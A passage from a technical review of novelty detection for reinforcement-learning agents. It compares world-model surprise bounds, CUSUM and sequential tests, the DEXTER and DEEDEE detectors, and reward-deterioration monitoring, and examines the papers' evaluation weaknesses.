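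Familiar images can fail that test. Suppose rooms A and B are equally common, and one view of room A looks much more like room B. Without the history, this image lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.1. If the history makes it certain that the agent is in A, surprise is zero, but the limit is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6. Surprise is above the limit, so the detector raises a false alarm even though the model predicted the step perfectly.

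Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the bound as a useful approximation without a strict guarantee. They note that KL divergence does not behave like an ordinary distance, so surprise may exceed the bound for reasons unrelated to novelty. They support the bound with observations from training. In unchanged Atari games, it stayed above surprise throughout. In a grid world, surprise was higher than the bound at first, so a detector using an untrained model would flag everything as novel, but the order reversed as the model learned. However, these curves show averages, and a detector has to classify individual steps.

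The claim that the method needs no threshold also needs some qualification, because comparing the two sides of the bound is equivalent to subtracting one from the other and using a threshold of zero. The derivation doesn't show that zero is the best threshold for a particular agent, and the size of each side may depend on the world model's training. Zollicoffer and colleagues used DreamerV2's default settings and suggest that changing them could show how sensitive the bound is.

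### PP-Mare

DreamerV2 can also turn a latent back into an image. The second detector from Zollicoffer and colleagues, PP-Mare (post–prior mean absolute reconstruction error), produces one image from the prior and one from the posterior and measures how much their pixels differ. When a door fails to open, the prior's image shows an open door and the posterior's shows a closed one.

PP-Mare needs a threshold, which early drafts of the paper set to 1. In those drafts, its false alarms came mainly at the start of episodes, when the history was too short for the model to predict a sensible image. Like other pixel-based scores, PP-Mare can also overlook a small but important object.

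### Tests in three groups of environments

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained each agent in an unchanged environment, then introduced a novelty in every episode without retraining the agent. In each altered environment, the agent took 50,000 steps, spread over a series of episodes. The environments came from three collections:

- In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, the agent collected a key, opened a door and walked to a goal. Novelties included a door that no longer opened, random teleportation, reversed movement and lava around the goal.
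- Among the Atari games, Freeway's cars became invisible or froze, Seaquest's player gained unlimited oxygen, and Boxing's player lost the use of one arm.
- In the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies and robots, they changed limb length, head size or pole mass, increased friction or joint damping, or added noise to the observations. Each change had a low and a high setting.

Both detectors were developed before the Atari and DeepMind Control tests were chosen, so the methods are less likely to have been designed around those results.

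Their main baseline was RIQN, the recurrent ensemble that samples possible next observations. The KL bound generally detected novelties sooner and raised fewer false alarms. In an early draft, it raised none in the unchanged grid world. The delay measure penalized an alarm three steps too early as much as one three steps too late, so a detector could not improve its result by flagging everything from the start.

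RIQN did better on several novelties in Cartpole, the pole-balancing task. On Quadruped, a four-legged robot, the KL method's AUROC for increased joint damping was close to 0.5. Damping may be hard to detect because it changes each frame only slightly. The history also includes recent frames, so the model may start to predict the slower movement, which would reduce the surprise.

The AUROC figures measure only surprise, the left-hand side of the inequality. They show how well surprise ranks novel steps above normal ones, but they don't show whether the limit is in the right place. An early draft gives the share of novel MiniGrid steps that the complete bound flagged, along with AUROCs:

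| Novelty | AUROC, KL method | AUROC, PP-Mare | AUROC, RIQN | Share of novel steps the KL bound flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door does not open | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Key cannot be picked up | 0.78 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Random teleportation | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Agent can only turn | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Lava | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Door missing | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
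| Empty grid | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Coloured objects to collect | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The missing door is the clearest case of a badly placed limit. The scores separated novel steps from normal ones well (AUROC 0.94), but the bound flagged only 14 per cent of the novel steps. In the invented example above, the same thing would happen if surprise rose from 0.5 to 3 while the limit stayed at 4. The detector would miss a sixfold increase that a threshold calibrated on normal data would probably catch.

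RIQN won only one of these eight comparisons. In that one, the key could not be picked up, and RIQN separated novel from normal steps perfectly. The published paper still lists this novelty among its tests but leaves it out of the results table. In the draft, two of RIQN's rows give the same precision and recall to five decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also compared surprise with the entropy of the agent's policy and found only a weak relationship at every stage of training. In these tests, bad predictions mostly did not make the policy less decisive, even though the policy in DreamerV2 receives only *h* and *z*. This adds to the evidence against policy entropy as a detector.

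### The claim to beat traditional methods

The paper's abstract claims an advantage over both "traditional machine learning novelty detection methods" and methods designed for reinforcement learning, but the main experiments hardly test the comparison with traditional methods. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues' conference poster, *Do World Models Already Have Built-In Anomaly Detection?*, lists three techniques: the KL bound (labelled latent-based), RIQN (ensemble-based) and PP-Mare (observation-based). Neither RIQN nor PP-Mare is a classical detector. RIQN was designed for reinforcement learning, while PP-Mare comes from the same paper as the KL bound and uses DreamerV2's history, including the agent's actions.

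The early drafts included a detector that measured DreamerV2's error in reconstructing each image and raised an alarm when that error was more than half a standard deviation above its average in earlier experience. The drafts compared three thresholds, based on images collected by an untrained agent, a trained agent or both. The detector found none of the changes that left the grid world's appearance intact. This is expected of a detector that scores single images, for the reasons given earlier for marginal-state detectors.

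The published version reduces this baseline to an appendix figure for a single novelty, lava. The figure shows the distributions of reconstruction errors with and without lava, which overlap so much that, according to Zollicoffer and colleagues, no threshold could separate them. This is good evidence against one simple score on one visual change, but little evidence about Mahalanobis distance, kernel density estimation or a separately trained autoencoder, none of which the paper tests as baselines.

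One draft supplemented the KL bound with the Mahalanobis distance calculated on the latent. The combination raised the AUROC for the stuck key from 0.78 to 0.89 and lowered it for lava from 0.73 to 0.53. The published paper keeps only the KL bound and PP-Mare.

No later study has compared the KL bound with classical detectors under the same conditions, so we don't know how it would rank against them. Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors in their paper on transition irreversibility, but none of them uses a world model.

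### The fake goal

In the fake-goal test, Zollicoffer and colleagues deactivated the goal in the grid world, so reaching it no longer had any effect. The KL bound's accuracy was only 0.49, which shows how much a world-model detector depends on where the policy went in training.

The agent had always started on the left and walked through the door to a goal on the right. It could look back at the door, but doing so brought no reward, and the policy soon stopped doing it. The world model's training data therefore contained almost no images of the door from behind. When the agent did see the door from that side, surprise was high and the detector raised an alarm, although the door had not changed.

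Zollicoffer and colleagues then trained an agent that started on both sides of the door. Its detector no longer flagged the back of the door, and accuracy rose to 0.91. The formula was the same in both tests, so the improvement came entirely from the training data. But the researchers chose the additional starting positions after learning what had caused the false alarms. An engineer preparing for unknown novelties would have to guess which neglected parts of the environment will matter.

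This problem is hard to avoid when the world model is trained alongside the policy. As the policy improves, it keeps to a few rewarding routes, so the world model receives fewer examples of everything else and the detector can end up with more blind spots.

### Other kinds of world model

The KL bound does not apply to every world model, because it requires two distributions over a latent, one from before the image and one from after it, and the engineer must be able to remove the history.

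IRIS uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a sequence of discrete image codes. Several terms in the bound have no exact equivalent in IRIS, so Zollicoffer and colleagues used substitutes. They imitated the missing history by switching off the transformer's stored computations from earlier steps, and the missing image by replacing it with zeros. The result depends on these substitutions. They describe the test as brief and leave better detection with IRIS to future work.

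Diamond generates the next image with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it. Because Diamond works mainly with images instead of a compact latent, Zollicoffer and colleagues used PP-Mare. Their result for a diffusion model therefore provides no evidence about the KL bound.

### Predicting several steps ahead

Domberg and Schildbach took a simpler approach with DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. At every step, the world model predicts the next 16 observations. Once those steps have passed, the detector compares the predictions with what happened:

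$$e_t=\frac1{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left|\hat x_{t+i}-x_{t+i}\right|$$

A longer horizon gives small errors time to grow, but it also dilutes a sudden fault, because the first complete window to include the fault contains only one faulty step out of 16. The predictions also depend on the actions the policy would choose in the predicted states. These may differ from the actions it actually takes, so part of the error can come from a different choice of action even when the environment has not changed.

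In one simulation, gravity increased by 50 per cent while a two-legged figure was walking. The figure dropped to its knees, and the error rose each time it tried to stand up and fell. In another, the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow tripled while the arm was holding a ball at its target. The smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0, but the error had already reached about 1.5 near the start of the episode, when the arm was picking up the ball normally. Any fixed threshold low enough to catch the elbow fault would have raised a false alarm during the pickup.

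They also struck a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick while it flew around a square. The prediction error peaked at the impact and returned to its earlier level after the quadcopter regained its balance. Even before the impact, the error fluctuated more than in simulation, partly because the real quadcopter climbed more slowly than the simulated one. During development, prediction errors helped them find reversed coordinate axes and delayed sensor readings.

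Domberg and Schildbach did not compare their detector with any others. They could not distinguish some changes from noise using the average error, although individual readings often still showed a difference. After the gear fault, for example, the largest discrepancy was in the elbow's rotational speed, while the position of the arm's base hardly changed. Domberg and Schildbach suggest monitoring separate readings or small groups of them, but each additional score adds another chance of a false alarm.

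Researchers have since used world models to monitor robots in more demanding tasks. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a detector for a real two-armed robot. The detector learns only from successful runs and uses a world model's uncertainty to distinguish them from failures. As in the previous section, the data violate the exchangeability assumption behind the conformal threshold. The world-model detectors were slower than all the alternatives in the study, but still fast enough for the robot.

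*FARM* (2026) freezes a trained world model and uses labelled examples to train a small additional network that extracts a failure score from the model's internal state. This network may therefore recognise known kinds of failure well, but the examples provide no direct information about unanticipated novelties.

### Discarding surprising sensors

Surprise can also influence what the agent does next. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use it to protect agents from faulty sensors. At each step, the agent considers different subsets of its sensors and uses the one that produces the least surprise:

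$$\min_i\;\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z\mid h,x^{(i)})\,\Vert\,p(z\mid h)\big]$$

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the combined input from subset *i*. A missing sensor would normally cause surprise too, so sensors were switched off at random during training to expose the model to missing inputs.

They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, and in Safety Gymnasium, a set of navigation tasks that penalise unsafe behaviour. They added glare, delays, blocked views and other disturbances, always leaving at least one sensor intact. When several sensors were affected, the agent kept more of its normal reward than agents that had trained with noisy data or with random sensor dropout alone.

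Agents with a single sensor use a different rule. If the world model reconstructs an image too poorly, the agent ignores the image and acts on the model's prediction. This rule needs a threshold, which the KL bound was meant to avoid.

Choosing the least surprising input is sensible only if the surprise comes from a sensor fault. Suppose a car's brakes have weakened, and its camera correctly shows it approaching an obstacle too fast. If another sensor is stuck on an earlier, normal reading, that reading may match the prediction better, and the agent would discard the camera's input. The tests covered only corrupted sensor data, so they do not show how the method handles changed dynamics.

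### Novelty detection during planning

A planner that uses a world model to compare plans may choose a bad one because the model, trained on little data about the situation, wrongly predicts success. A planner that relies on value estimates has the same weakness.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, penalise plans that lead through unfamiliar predicted states. They start from DINO-WM, a world model that compresses images with a pretrained vision network, and train a variational autoencoder on the latents of the same training images. The cost of a plan with *T* actions is

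$$L=\lVert z_{T+1}-z_{\text{goal}}\rVert^2+w\sum_{i=2}^{T+1}\lVert z_i-g(z_i)\rVert^2,$$

up to constant factors. The first term measures how far the predicted final latent is from the goal. The second adds up the errors the autoencoder *g* makes in rebuilding each predicted latent, with a weight *w*.

For example, plan A might have a predicted goal error of 1 and a total reconstruction error of 8, while plan B has 2 for each. Without the reconstruction penalty, the planner chooses A. With a penalty weight of 0.25, A scores 3 and B scores 2.5, so it chooses B. The planner samples many plans, keeps those with the lowest scores, draws new plans similar to them, and repeats.

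They tested this in simulations where a robot arm pushed small particles, pushed a rope or moved a cloth. They deliberately used little training data, so that the world model would be imperfect. The results give the Chamfer distance between the final arrangement and the goal, which is based on the distance from each particle to its nearest counterpart. Lower is better:

| Task | No penalty | Weight 0.125 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.375 | Weight 0.5 |
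|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The main comparison uses the best weight for each task, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would with a weight chosen in advance. Still, a weight of 0.25 reduced the distance on all three tasks, by 7 per cent for particles, 18 per cent for rope and 42 per cent for cloth. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because each figure is an average over only five scenes, and the results for cloth rise and fall irregularly as the weight increases.

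The autoencoder is a marginal-state detector applied to predicted states. It can steer the robot away from a situation before the robot enters it, which the KL bound can't do because the bound needs the next image. But the autoencoder never compares a prediction with the outcome. If the rope became stiffer after training, the world model would still predict familiar rope shapes, and the penalty would stay low even though the real rope moved differently.

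Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the penalty also discourages unfamiliar but harmless states. If the only route to a goal passes through such a state, a large penalty weight can rank a familiar plan that fails above an unfamiliar one that would have worked.

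## Detectors that accumulate evidence over time

A fault too small to stand out at any single step can be obvious over a hundred steps, because its effects add up while random noise largely cancels out. Suppose a detector's normal scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises their average by 0.5. Single faulty steps are hard to tell from normal ones, with an AUROC of 0.64. Over 25 independent steps, the fault adds 12.5 to the sum of the scores, while the sum's standard deviation is only 5, so the AUROC rises to 0.96.

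The simplest way to use this effect is a moving average, like the one ACTI takes over its last 20 scores. In tests by Mittag and colleagues, this averaging improved ACTI's accuracy more than including the action did. But a fixed window is always a compromise, because just after a fault begins the window still consists mostly of normal steps, and a slow fault may need a longer window.

### CUSUM

The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, needs no fixed window. It keeps a running total of how far a signal exceeds its normal average:

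$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k)$$

Here *e*ₜ is the signal at step *t*, such as a prediction error, and ν is its normal average. The detector subtracts a constant *k*, called the *slack*, at every step. It raises an alarm when *g*ₜ reaches a threshold *h*.

If a signal has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal operation, and the slack is 0.5, each step adds −0.5 on average, so the total keeps falling back to zero. Values of 0.3, 1.2 and −0.9, for example, produce totals of 0, 0.7 and 0. If a fault then raises the average by one standard deviation, each step adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, and the total reaches a threshold of 5 after about ten steps.

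The floor at zero is essential. Without it, 200 normal steps would take the total to about −100, and the fault would then need about 210 steps to raise it to 5. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026) notes that a rule without the floor can look excellent because its expected time to a false alarm is infinite and it quickly detects a fault that is present from the start. However, its worst-case delay is also infinite.

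The slack determines which faults accumulate. A shift of 0.3 is smaller than the slack of 0.5, so the total still tends downwards and any alarm is due to chance. Reducing the slack makes small shifts easier to detect but lets ordinary noise build up.

For independent Gaussian scores, standard calculations give these averages:

| Rule | Steps between false alarms | Steps to detect a shift of 1 | Steps to detect a shift of 4 |
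|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on any single score above 3.07 | 930 | 52 | 1.2 |
| CUSUM, threshold 5 | 930 | 10 | 2 |
| CUSUM, threshold 8 | 19,000 | 16 | 3 |

At the same rate of false alarms, CUSUM detects the small shift about five times faster than a threshold on single scores, but it is slightly slower to detect the large one.

### Delay against false alarms

CUSUM grew out of *sequential testing*, in which an observer decides after each new observation whether to stop or to collect more. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two known distributions, p₀ for normal data and p₁ for faulty data, by adding up the evidence:

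$$L_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{p_1(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}$$

The observer accepts that the data are faulty if *L* reaches an upper boundary, or accepts that they are normal and stops if *L* reaches a lower one. For error rates of 1 per cent, the boundaries are roughly 4.6 and −4.6.

A monitor must keep running even when the evidence so far points to no fault, because one may begin later. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new test at every step, with no lower boundary, and raising an alarm as soon as any test reaches the upper boundary. For a Gaussian whose mean rises from 0 to 1, the log-likelihood ratio added at each step is *x* − 0.5, and the 0.5 is the slack in the example. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses no separate slack because the log-likelihood ratio is already negative on average before a change and positive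 after it.

*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021) states the aim as minimising the worst-case expected delay while keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. As *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) explains, CUSUM offers the best possible trade-off between worst-case delay and the average time to a false alarm. When that average time, γ, is long, the delay is approximately

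$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\log\gamma}{I},$$

where *I* is the average evidence that each faulty step provides. For a Gaussian shift of δ standard deviations, *I* is δ²/2. Halving the shift therefore makes the delay four times as long, whereas lengthening the time between false alarms from a thousand steps to a million only doubles it.

The agent's behaviour also affects *I*. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) defines the best policy for change detection as the one that leads to the fastest alarm. That policy may not earn the most reward, a conflict that also arises when GalilAI makes a robot do headstands.

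The optimality result assumes that both distributions are known and, in its basic form, that successive observations are independent. In novelty detection, p₁ is unknown, so detectors add up anomaly scores instead of likelihood ratios and lose the guarantee. Scores along a trajectory are also correlated. If a cart crosses gravel, it produces a run of large but normal prediction errors, and the total climbs as it would during a fault. To deal with this, the driving monitor in *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection* keeps a separate total and threshold for each of several modes, which shortened detection delays at the same or a lower rate of false alarms.

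CUSUM also cannot detect a change if the signal it accumulates carries no evidence of that change. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues included a fault that grows over 200 steps and expected it to suit CUSUM, but PEDM's prediction error did best on it. Over all nine faults, CUSUM's average AUROC was 0.495, while a detector that summarised windows of several steps averaged 0.839.

Forecasting further ahead does not replace accumulating evidence either. When Danesh and Fern made RIQN predict more steps ahead, its alarms typically came later by about the number of extra steps, and false alarms did not decrease.

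### DEXTER

At each step, DEXTER, the detector from Nasvytis and colleagues, takes the last ten values of every state reading. A standard software library, tsfresh, turns each reading's ten values into 794 features, such as the number of peaks, the median, the strength of various frequencies, and the *autocorrelation*, which measures how closely each value resembles earlier ones. Most of these features must overlap heavily, since they come from the same ten numbers. The researchers wanted to cover as many kinds of anomaly as possible without guessing which would occur.

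An *isolation forest* then scores the features. This algorithm, which dates from 2008, relies on unusual points being easy to separate from the rest. It builds many random trees, each of which repeatedly picks a feature and cuts the data at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. Take five values of one feature: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. The first cut falls somewhere between 1 and 20, and it isolates the 20 whenever it falls above 4, which happens 84 per cent of the time. No single cut can isolate the 3. The usual score is

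$$s(x)=2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)},$$

where h̄(x) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate *x*, and c(n) is the number typically needed among *n* points. A typical point scores 0.5, and one that needs half as many cuts scores 0.71.

DEXTER fits a separate forest to each state reading and averages the forests' scores, which keeps it simple but limits what it can detect. It can miss a dangerous combination of a lander's height and speed if each follows a normal pattern on its own, because no forest receives both. If one of Humanoid's 45 readings fails, averaging with the other 44 dilutes its score. Nasvytis and colleagues did not test noise that is correlated across readings.

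A second version, DEXTER+C, passes the score *A*ₜ to CUSUM:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+A_t-\bar A)$$

Ā is the average score on normal data. This formula omits the usual slack term, which would pull the total back towards zero in normal operation. Without it, the total tends to rise the longer an episode lasts, so the threshold suits only episodes about as long as those used for calibration. A robot that ran continuously would eventually trigger an alarm even without a fault.

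The published pseudocode is also inconsistent, because it stops the running total from falling below zero in deployment but not when calculating the threshold from normal episodes. A total with this floor reaches higher peaks, so if the experiments followed the pseudocode, more than the intended 1 per cent of normal episodes would raise an alarm. The rate would be about 2 per cent if the scores were independent.

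### Noise that changes only its pattern

Nasvytis and colleagues wanted to test faults that persist, such as an altimeter that used to err high or low at random and then errs high for many readings in a row. They generated noise in which each value depends on an earlier one:

$$Y_t=\phi Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t\qquad\text{or}\qquad Y_t=\phi Y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t$$

Here ε is fresh random noise, and φ, which is 0.95 in their illustrations, sets the strength of the correlation. The left-hand formula gives one-step correlation and the right-hand one gives two-step correlation.

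Nasvytis and colleagues first trained each policy with uncorrelated noise, so noise itself was not new. At a random step of each test episode, the noise became correlated. They state that its size stayed the same, which requires a smaller ε, because with an unchanged ε and φ = 0.95 the noise would become 3.2 times as large. The printed formula omits this adjustment, but PEDM's results suggest that they made it, since noise three times as large should have raised PEDM's prediction errors.

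If the size of the noise is constant, each individual reading has the same distribution before and after onset, but the distribution of the average of ten readings changes. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten values has a standard deviation of 0.32 if the values are uncorrelated, 0.92 under one-step correlation and 0.68 under two-step correlation.

In the simplest task, called ARTS, the agent observes nothing but the noise. Nasvytis and colleagues compared DEXTER with PEDM and with two detectors from statistics, by Chan and by Chen and colleagues (OCD), which look for changes in the average of many data streams:

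| Detector | AUROC, one-step | AUROC, two-step |
|---|---|---|
| DEXTER | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| OCD | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Chan | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| PEDM | 0.51 | 0.50 |

PEDM could not detect these correlations because it had learned that the next reading was unpredictable, and its prediction errors stayed the same size. Nasvytis and colleagues also applied CUSUM to PEDM's scores. DEXTER+C took 20 steps to detect one-step correlation and 28 for two-step correlation, while the PEDM version averaged 200 steps, the value for an episode with no alarm.

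They then added the noise to three control tasks. In 18 tests it distorted the observations (a sensory anomaly), and in 12 it altered the state itself before each transition (a semantic anomaly). Each test used light, medium or strong noise, which reduced the reward of a policy trained with it by about 1, 25 or 50 per cent respectively. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 28 of the 30 tests.

Its lead was much less useful on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. When the noise altered the arm's state with one-step correlation, DEXTER scored between 0.51 and 0.56, and DEXTER+C missed the change in nearly every episode. PEDM had its only success on Reacher, scoring 0.81 to 0.87 with one-step correlation in the observations, compared with 0.50 or 0.51 with two-step correlation. This is expected of a model that compares only neighbouring observations, although PEDM did not do similarly well on CartPole.

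Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.3, which rates faulty steps as more normal than fault-free ones, appears as 0.7. An operator could use such a detector only if they knew in advance whether a fault would raise or lower its scores.

### Results on the older faults

Nasvytis and colleagues also ran both detectors on five faults from Haider and colleagues, such as a changed body mass or a constant error in the actions. Each fault had a minor and a severe version. The averages over the five faults are:

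| Task | Severity | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Minor | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| CartPole | Severe | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Reacher | Minor | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Reacher | Severe | 0.89 | 0.68 |

PEDM did better on nine of the ten severe faults, and DEXTER did better on nine of the ten minor ones. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to DEXTER needing a longer stretch of data, and they suggest combining the two detectors. The alarm times on CartPole support their explanation, since PEDM with CUSUM detected the severe faults within 3 steps on average, while DEXTER+C took 50 or more.

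But a slow detector should still find a severe fault at least as easily as a minor one, and DEXTER's AUROC was lower for the severe version of nine out of ten faults. On CartPole, the pole may fall before many full windows have passed, which could explain the lower AUROC there. This explanation is less convincing for Reacher because nothing in it can fall over.

DEXTER's results on minor faults are also strangely uniform. Across ten combinations of task and fault, its AUROC stayed between 0.71 and 0.76, and DEXTER+C's average detection time stayed between 42 and 54 steps. Faults this different would normally vary more in difficulty. These results may partly reflect something the tests have in common, such as a gradual rise in DEXTER's scores during any episode.

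On Reacher, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 for a severe constant error in the actions, but with CUSUM it took 192 steps on average to raise an alarm, which means it missed the fault in most episodes. A few normal episodes with very large prediction errors could have pushed the threshold too high for most faulty episodes to reach.

### DEEDEE

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept DEXTER's ten-step windows and isolation forests but replaced the 794 features with two. One is the average of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value *x*_w is to the earlier ones:

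$$k=s\cdot\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w-x_i)^2\right)$$

The similarity is highest when the reading has barely changed, and σ sets how quickly it falls as the values spread out. The constant *s* only rescales the feature, which does not affect an isolation forest because its splits scale with the range of the data.

Aljaafari and colleagues claim an average gain of about 5 percentage points over strong baselines and a 600-fold saving in computation. Their results on correlated noise give these averages:

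| Where the noise acts | Task | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | CartPole | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Observations | Reacher | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| State | CartPole | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| State | Reacher | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Most of the gain comes from Reacher. On the older faults, DEEDEE was usually level with DEXTER or slightly worse. PEDM still scored much higher on four of the five severe Reacher faults, for example 0.99 against 0.65 for noisy actions.

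The saving in computation refers to training time relative to DEXTER. DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, while DEXTER took 20 minutes. PEDM took 4 minutes, so the saving over PEDM is closer to 110-fold.

The comparison has weaknesses. Every baseline score on correlated noise matches the DEXTER paper to two decimal places, which suggests that Aljaafari and colleagues reused those figures instead of running the detectors on DEEDEE's test episodes. For a changed body mass on Reacher, they report DEXTER scores of 0.85 and 0.88, but the DEXTER paper reports 0.71 and 0.73. The higher figures match DEXTER's scores on another task, Pusher, so they may be a copying error. Aljaafari and colleagues also tuned σ on 100 additional episodes, while DEXTER had no equivalent step.

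Aljaafari and colleagues were puzzled that DEEDEE could detect correlated noise, because neither feature measures correlation over time. One explanation is that correlation changes both features markedly, even though each reading on its own looks the same. Correlation nearly triples the spread of the ten-step average, as calculated above, and brings neighbouring values closer together. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sum of squared differences in the similarity formula averages 18 without correlation and about 4 with one-step correlation.

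The average alone often gave respectable results. On CartPole with noisy observations, a version of DEEDEE that used only the average scored 0.80 in five of the six tests and 0.87 in the other.

### A classical algorithm with a longer input

DEXTER was designed for reinforcement learning, but this report counts it as a classical detector because its scoring algorithm is general-purpose and uses neither the agent's actions nor a model of the environment. It outperformed PEDM, an RL-specific detector, on correlated noise because of the input it was given. An isolation forest that received one reading at a time would have had an AUROC of 0.5 on ARTS, like any other marginal-state detector. The same forest could have detected the correlation if it had received PEDM's last ten prediction errors instead of only the latest, because those errors become correlated too.

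One type of detector receives ten observations and the other receives one transition, so the experiments compare amounts of input at least as much as they compare types of detector. A fair test would give both types the same stretch of trajectory.

Even with a longer series of observations, the detector still needs the action as an input. If the cart with crossed wires often switches between left and right, ten successive speeds may look like those from an ordinary mixture of pushes.

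### Monitoring the reward

Operators ultimately care whether a trained agent still does its job, which the reward measures directly if it is available in deployment. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) developed a test for a lasting fall in reward. The test needs only rewards recorded from normal episodes, without a model of the environment or access to the policy.

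Adding up the rewards and watching the total is a poor test, because some steps are much noisier than others. Suppose an episode has two steps whose rewards vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault lowers both by 1. The total falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fall is only a fifth of a standard deviation. If the noisy step counts for a hundredth as much as the other, the weighted total falls by one standard deviation, which makes the fault five times as clear. Greenberg and Mannor calculate such weights from the covariance matrix Σ of the rewards:

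$$s(X)=\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}X$$

*X* is the sequence of rewards and **1** is a row of ones. The paper proves that a threshold on this sum is the best possible test for Gaussian rewards that all fall by the same amount.

To set the threshold, they draw whole episodes at random from the recorded data and join them into long artificial runs. This preserves the correlations within each episode, which in HalfCheetah last for hundreds of steps. They then choose the threshold at which 5 per cent of runs of 30 or 50 episodes raise an alarm. On new normal data, the false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5 per cent.

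One set of experiments raised the *control cost*, the part of the reward that penalises effort. The paper's tests detected the change every time, usually within a few episodes. CUSUM and a test on the average reward rarely did, and on Pendulum the average-reward test failed even when the control cost tripled. Because the standard methods ignore the differences in noise, more data could make them less accurate. In some HalfCheetah experiments, they did better with the first 100 steps than with ten full episodes of 1,000 steps each.

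The weighting can make detection worse if the fault slightly raises the reward at the most heavily weighted steps. This happened with a longer pole in Pendulum, and Greenberg and Mannor recommend running several tests in parallel to guard against it.

A higher control cost changes neither the observations nor the dynamics, and a fixed policy acts exactly as before, so detectors that don't use reward could not detect it. But they would detect changes that leave the reward intact, including some that an operator might prefer to ignore. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* accounts for this preference by using a CUSUM on rewards, with a setting for how much loss of average reward to tolerate before an alarm.

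Zollicoffer and colleagues object that a fall in reward may come too late, which matters more for some faults than others. Greenberg and Mannor write that operators often need to learn of a change within tens of episodes, but of a critical failure within less than one. Their test can raise an alarm partway through an episode, since on HalfCheetah it runs every 25 steps and an episode lasts 1,000. But it detected a 10 per cent rise in control cost only by looking back over many episodes. That is fast enough to detect a joint wearing out over weeks, but too slow to keep a robot from falling down a staircase.

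The delay comes partly from the choice of signal. A robot with a weakened motor may collect its normal reward until it falls, while its prediction errors rise the first time the motor pushes too weakly. Greenberg and Mannor's test works on any signal recorded over repeated episodes, so an operator could apply it to those errors instead of to reward.

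## Thresholds, tuning and the choice of test novelties

A novelty is by definition something that nobody anticipated during training, but a researcher must create one to test a detector. Zollicoffer and colleagues call this a conundrum, because the researcher knows the novelties and must keep them from influencing the agent's training. If knowledge of the novelties influences the detector's settings, or knowledge of the detector influences the choice of novelties, the test results will probably look better than the detector's performance in deployment.

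This leakage can occur even without training on faulty data. If a researcher tries five window lengths and reports the one that works best on the test faults, those faults have influenced the choice of window length.

### Tuning a baseline for each environment

RIQN raises alarms with CUSUM, so it needs both a threshold and a slack. Danesh and Fern give one pair of values, a threshold of 0.01 and a slack of 0.0018. Zollicoffer and colleagues adjusted both settings when they used RIQN as a baseline:

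| Environment | Threshold | Slack | RIQN's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 | 17% |
| Kangaroo | 0.01 | 0.01 | 39% |
| Freeway | 0.0000001 | 0.000000001 | 24% |
| Seaquest | 0.01 | 0.001 | 43% |
| MiniGrid | 0.01 | 0.01 | 52% |
| DeepMind Control | 0.1 | 0.1 | 28% on average |

Their own KL bound had a false-positive rate of at most 1 per cent in all of these environments.

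Some adjustment of the threshold between environments is legitimate, because the running total has the same units as the anomaly score. If normal scores are a thousand times smaller in one environment, the threshold should be smaller too, and an engineer can determine this from normal runs alone. Once the slack is fixed, the engineer can raise the threshold until normal runs produce a tolerable number of false alarms, without knowing anything about future faults. Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that setting any threshold requires at least implicit knowledge of the anomalies to come. That is true of the slack, which works best at about half the size of the expected shift.

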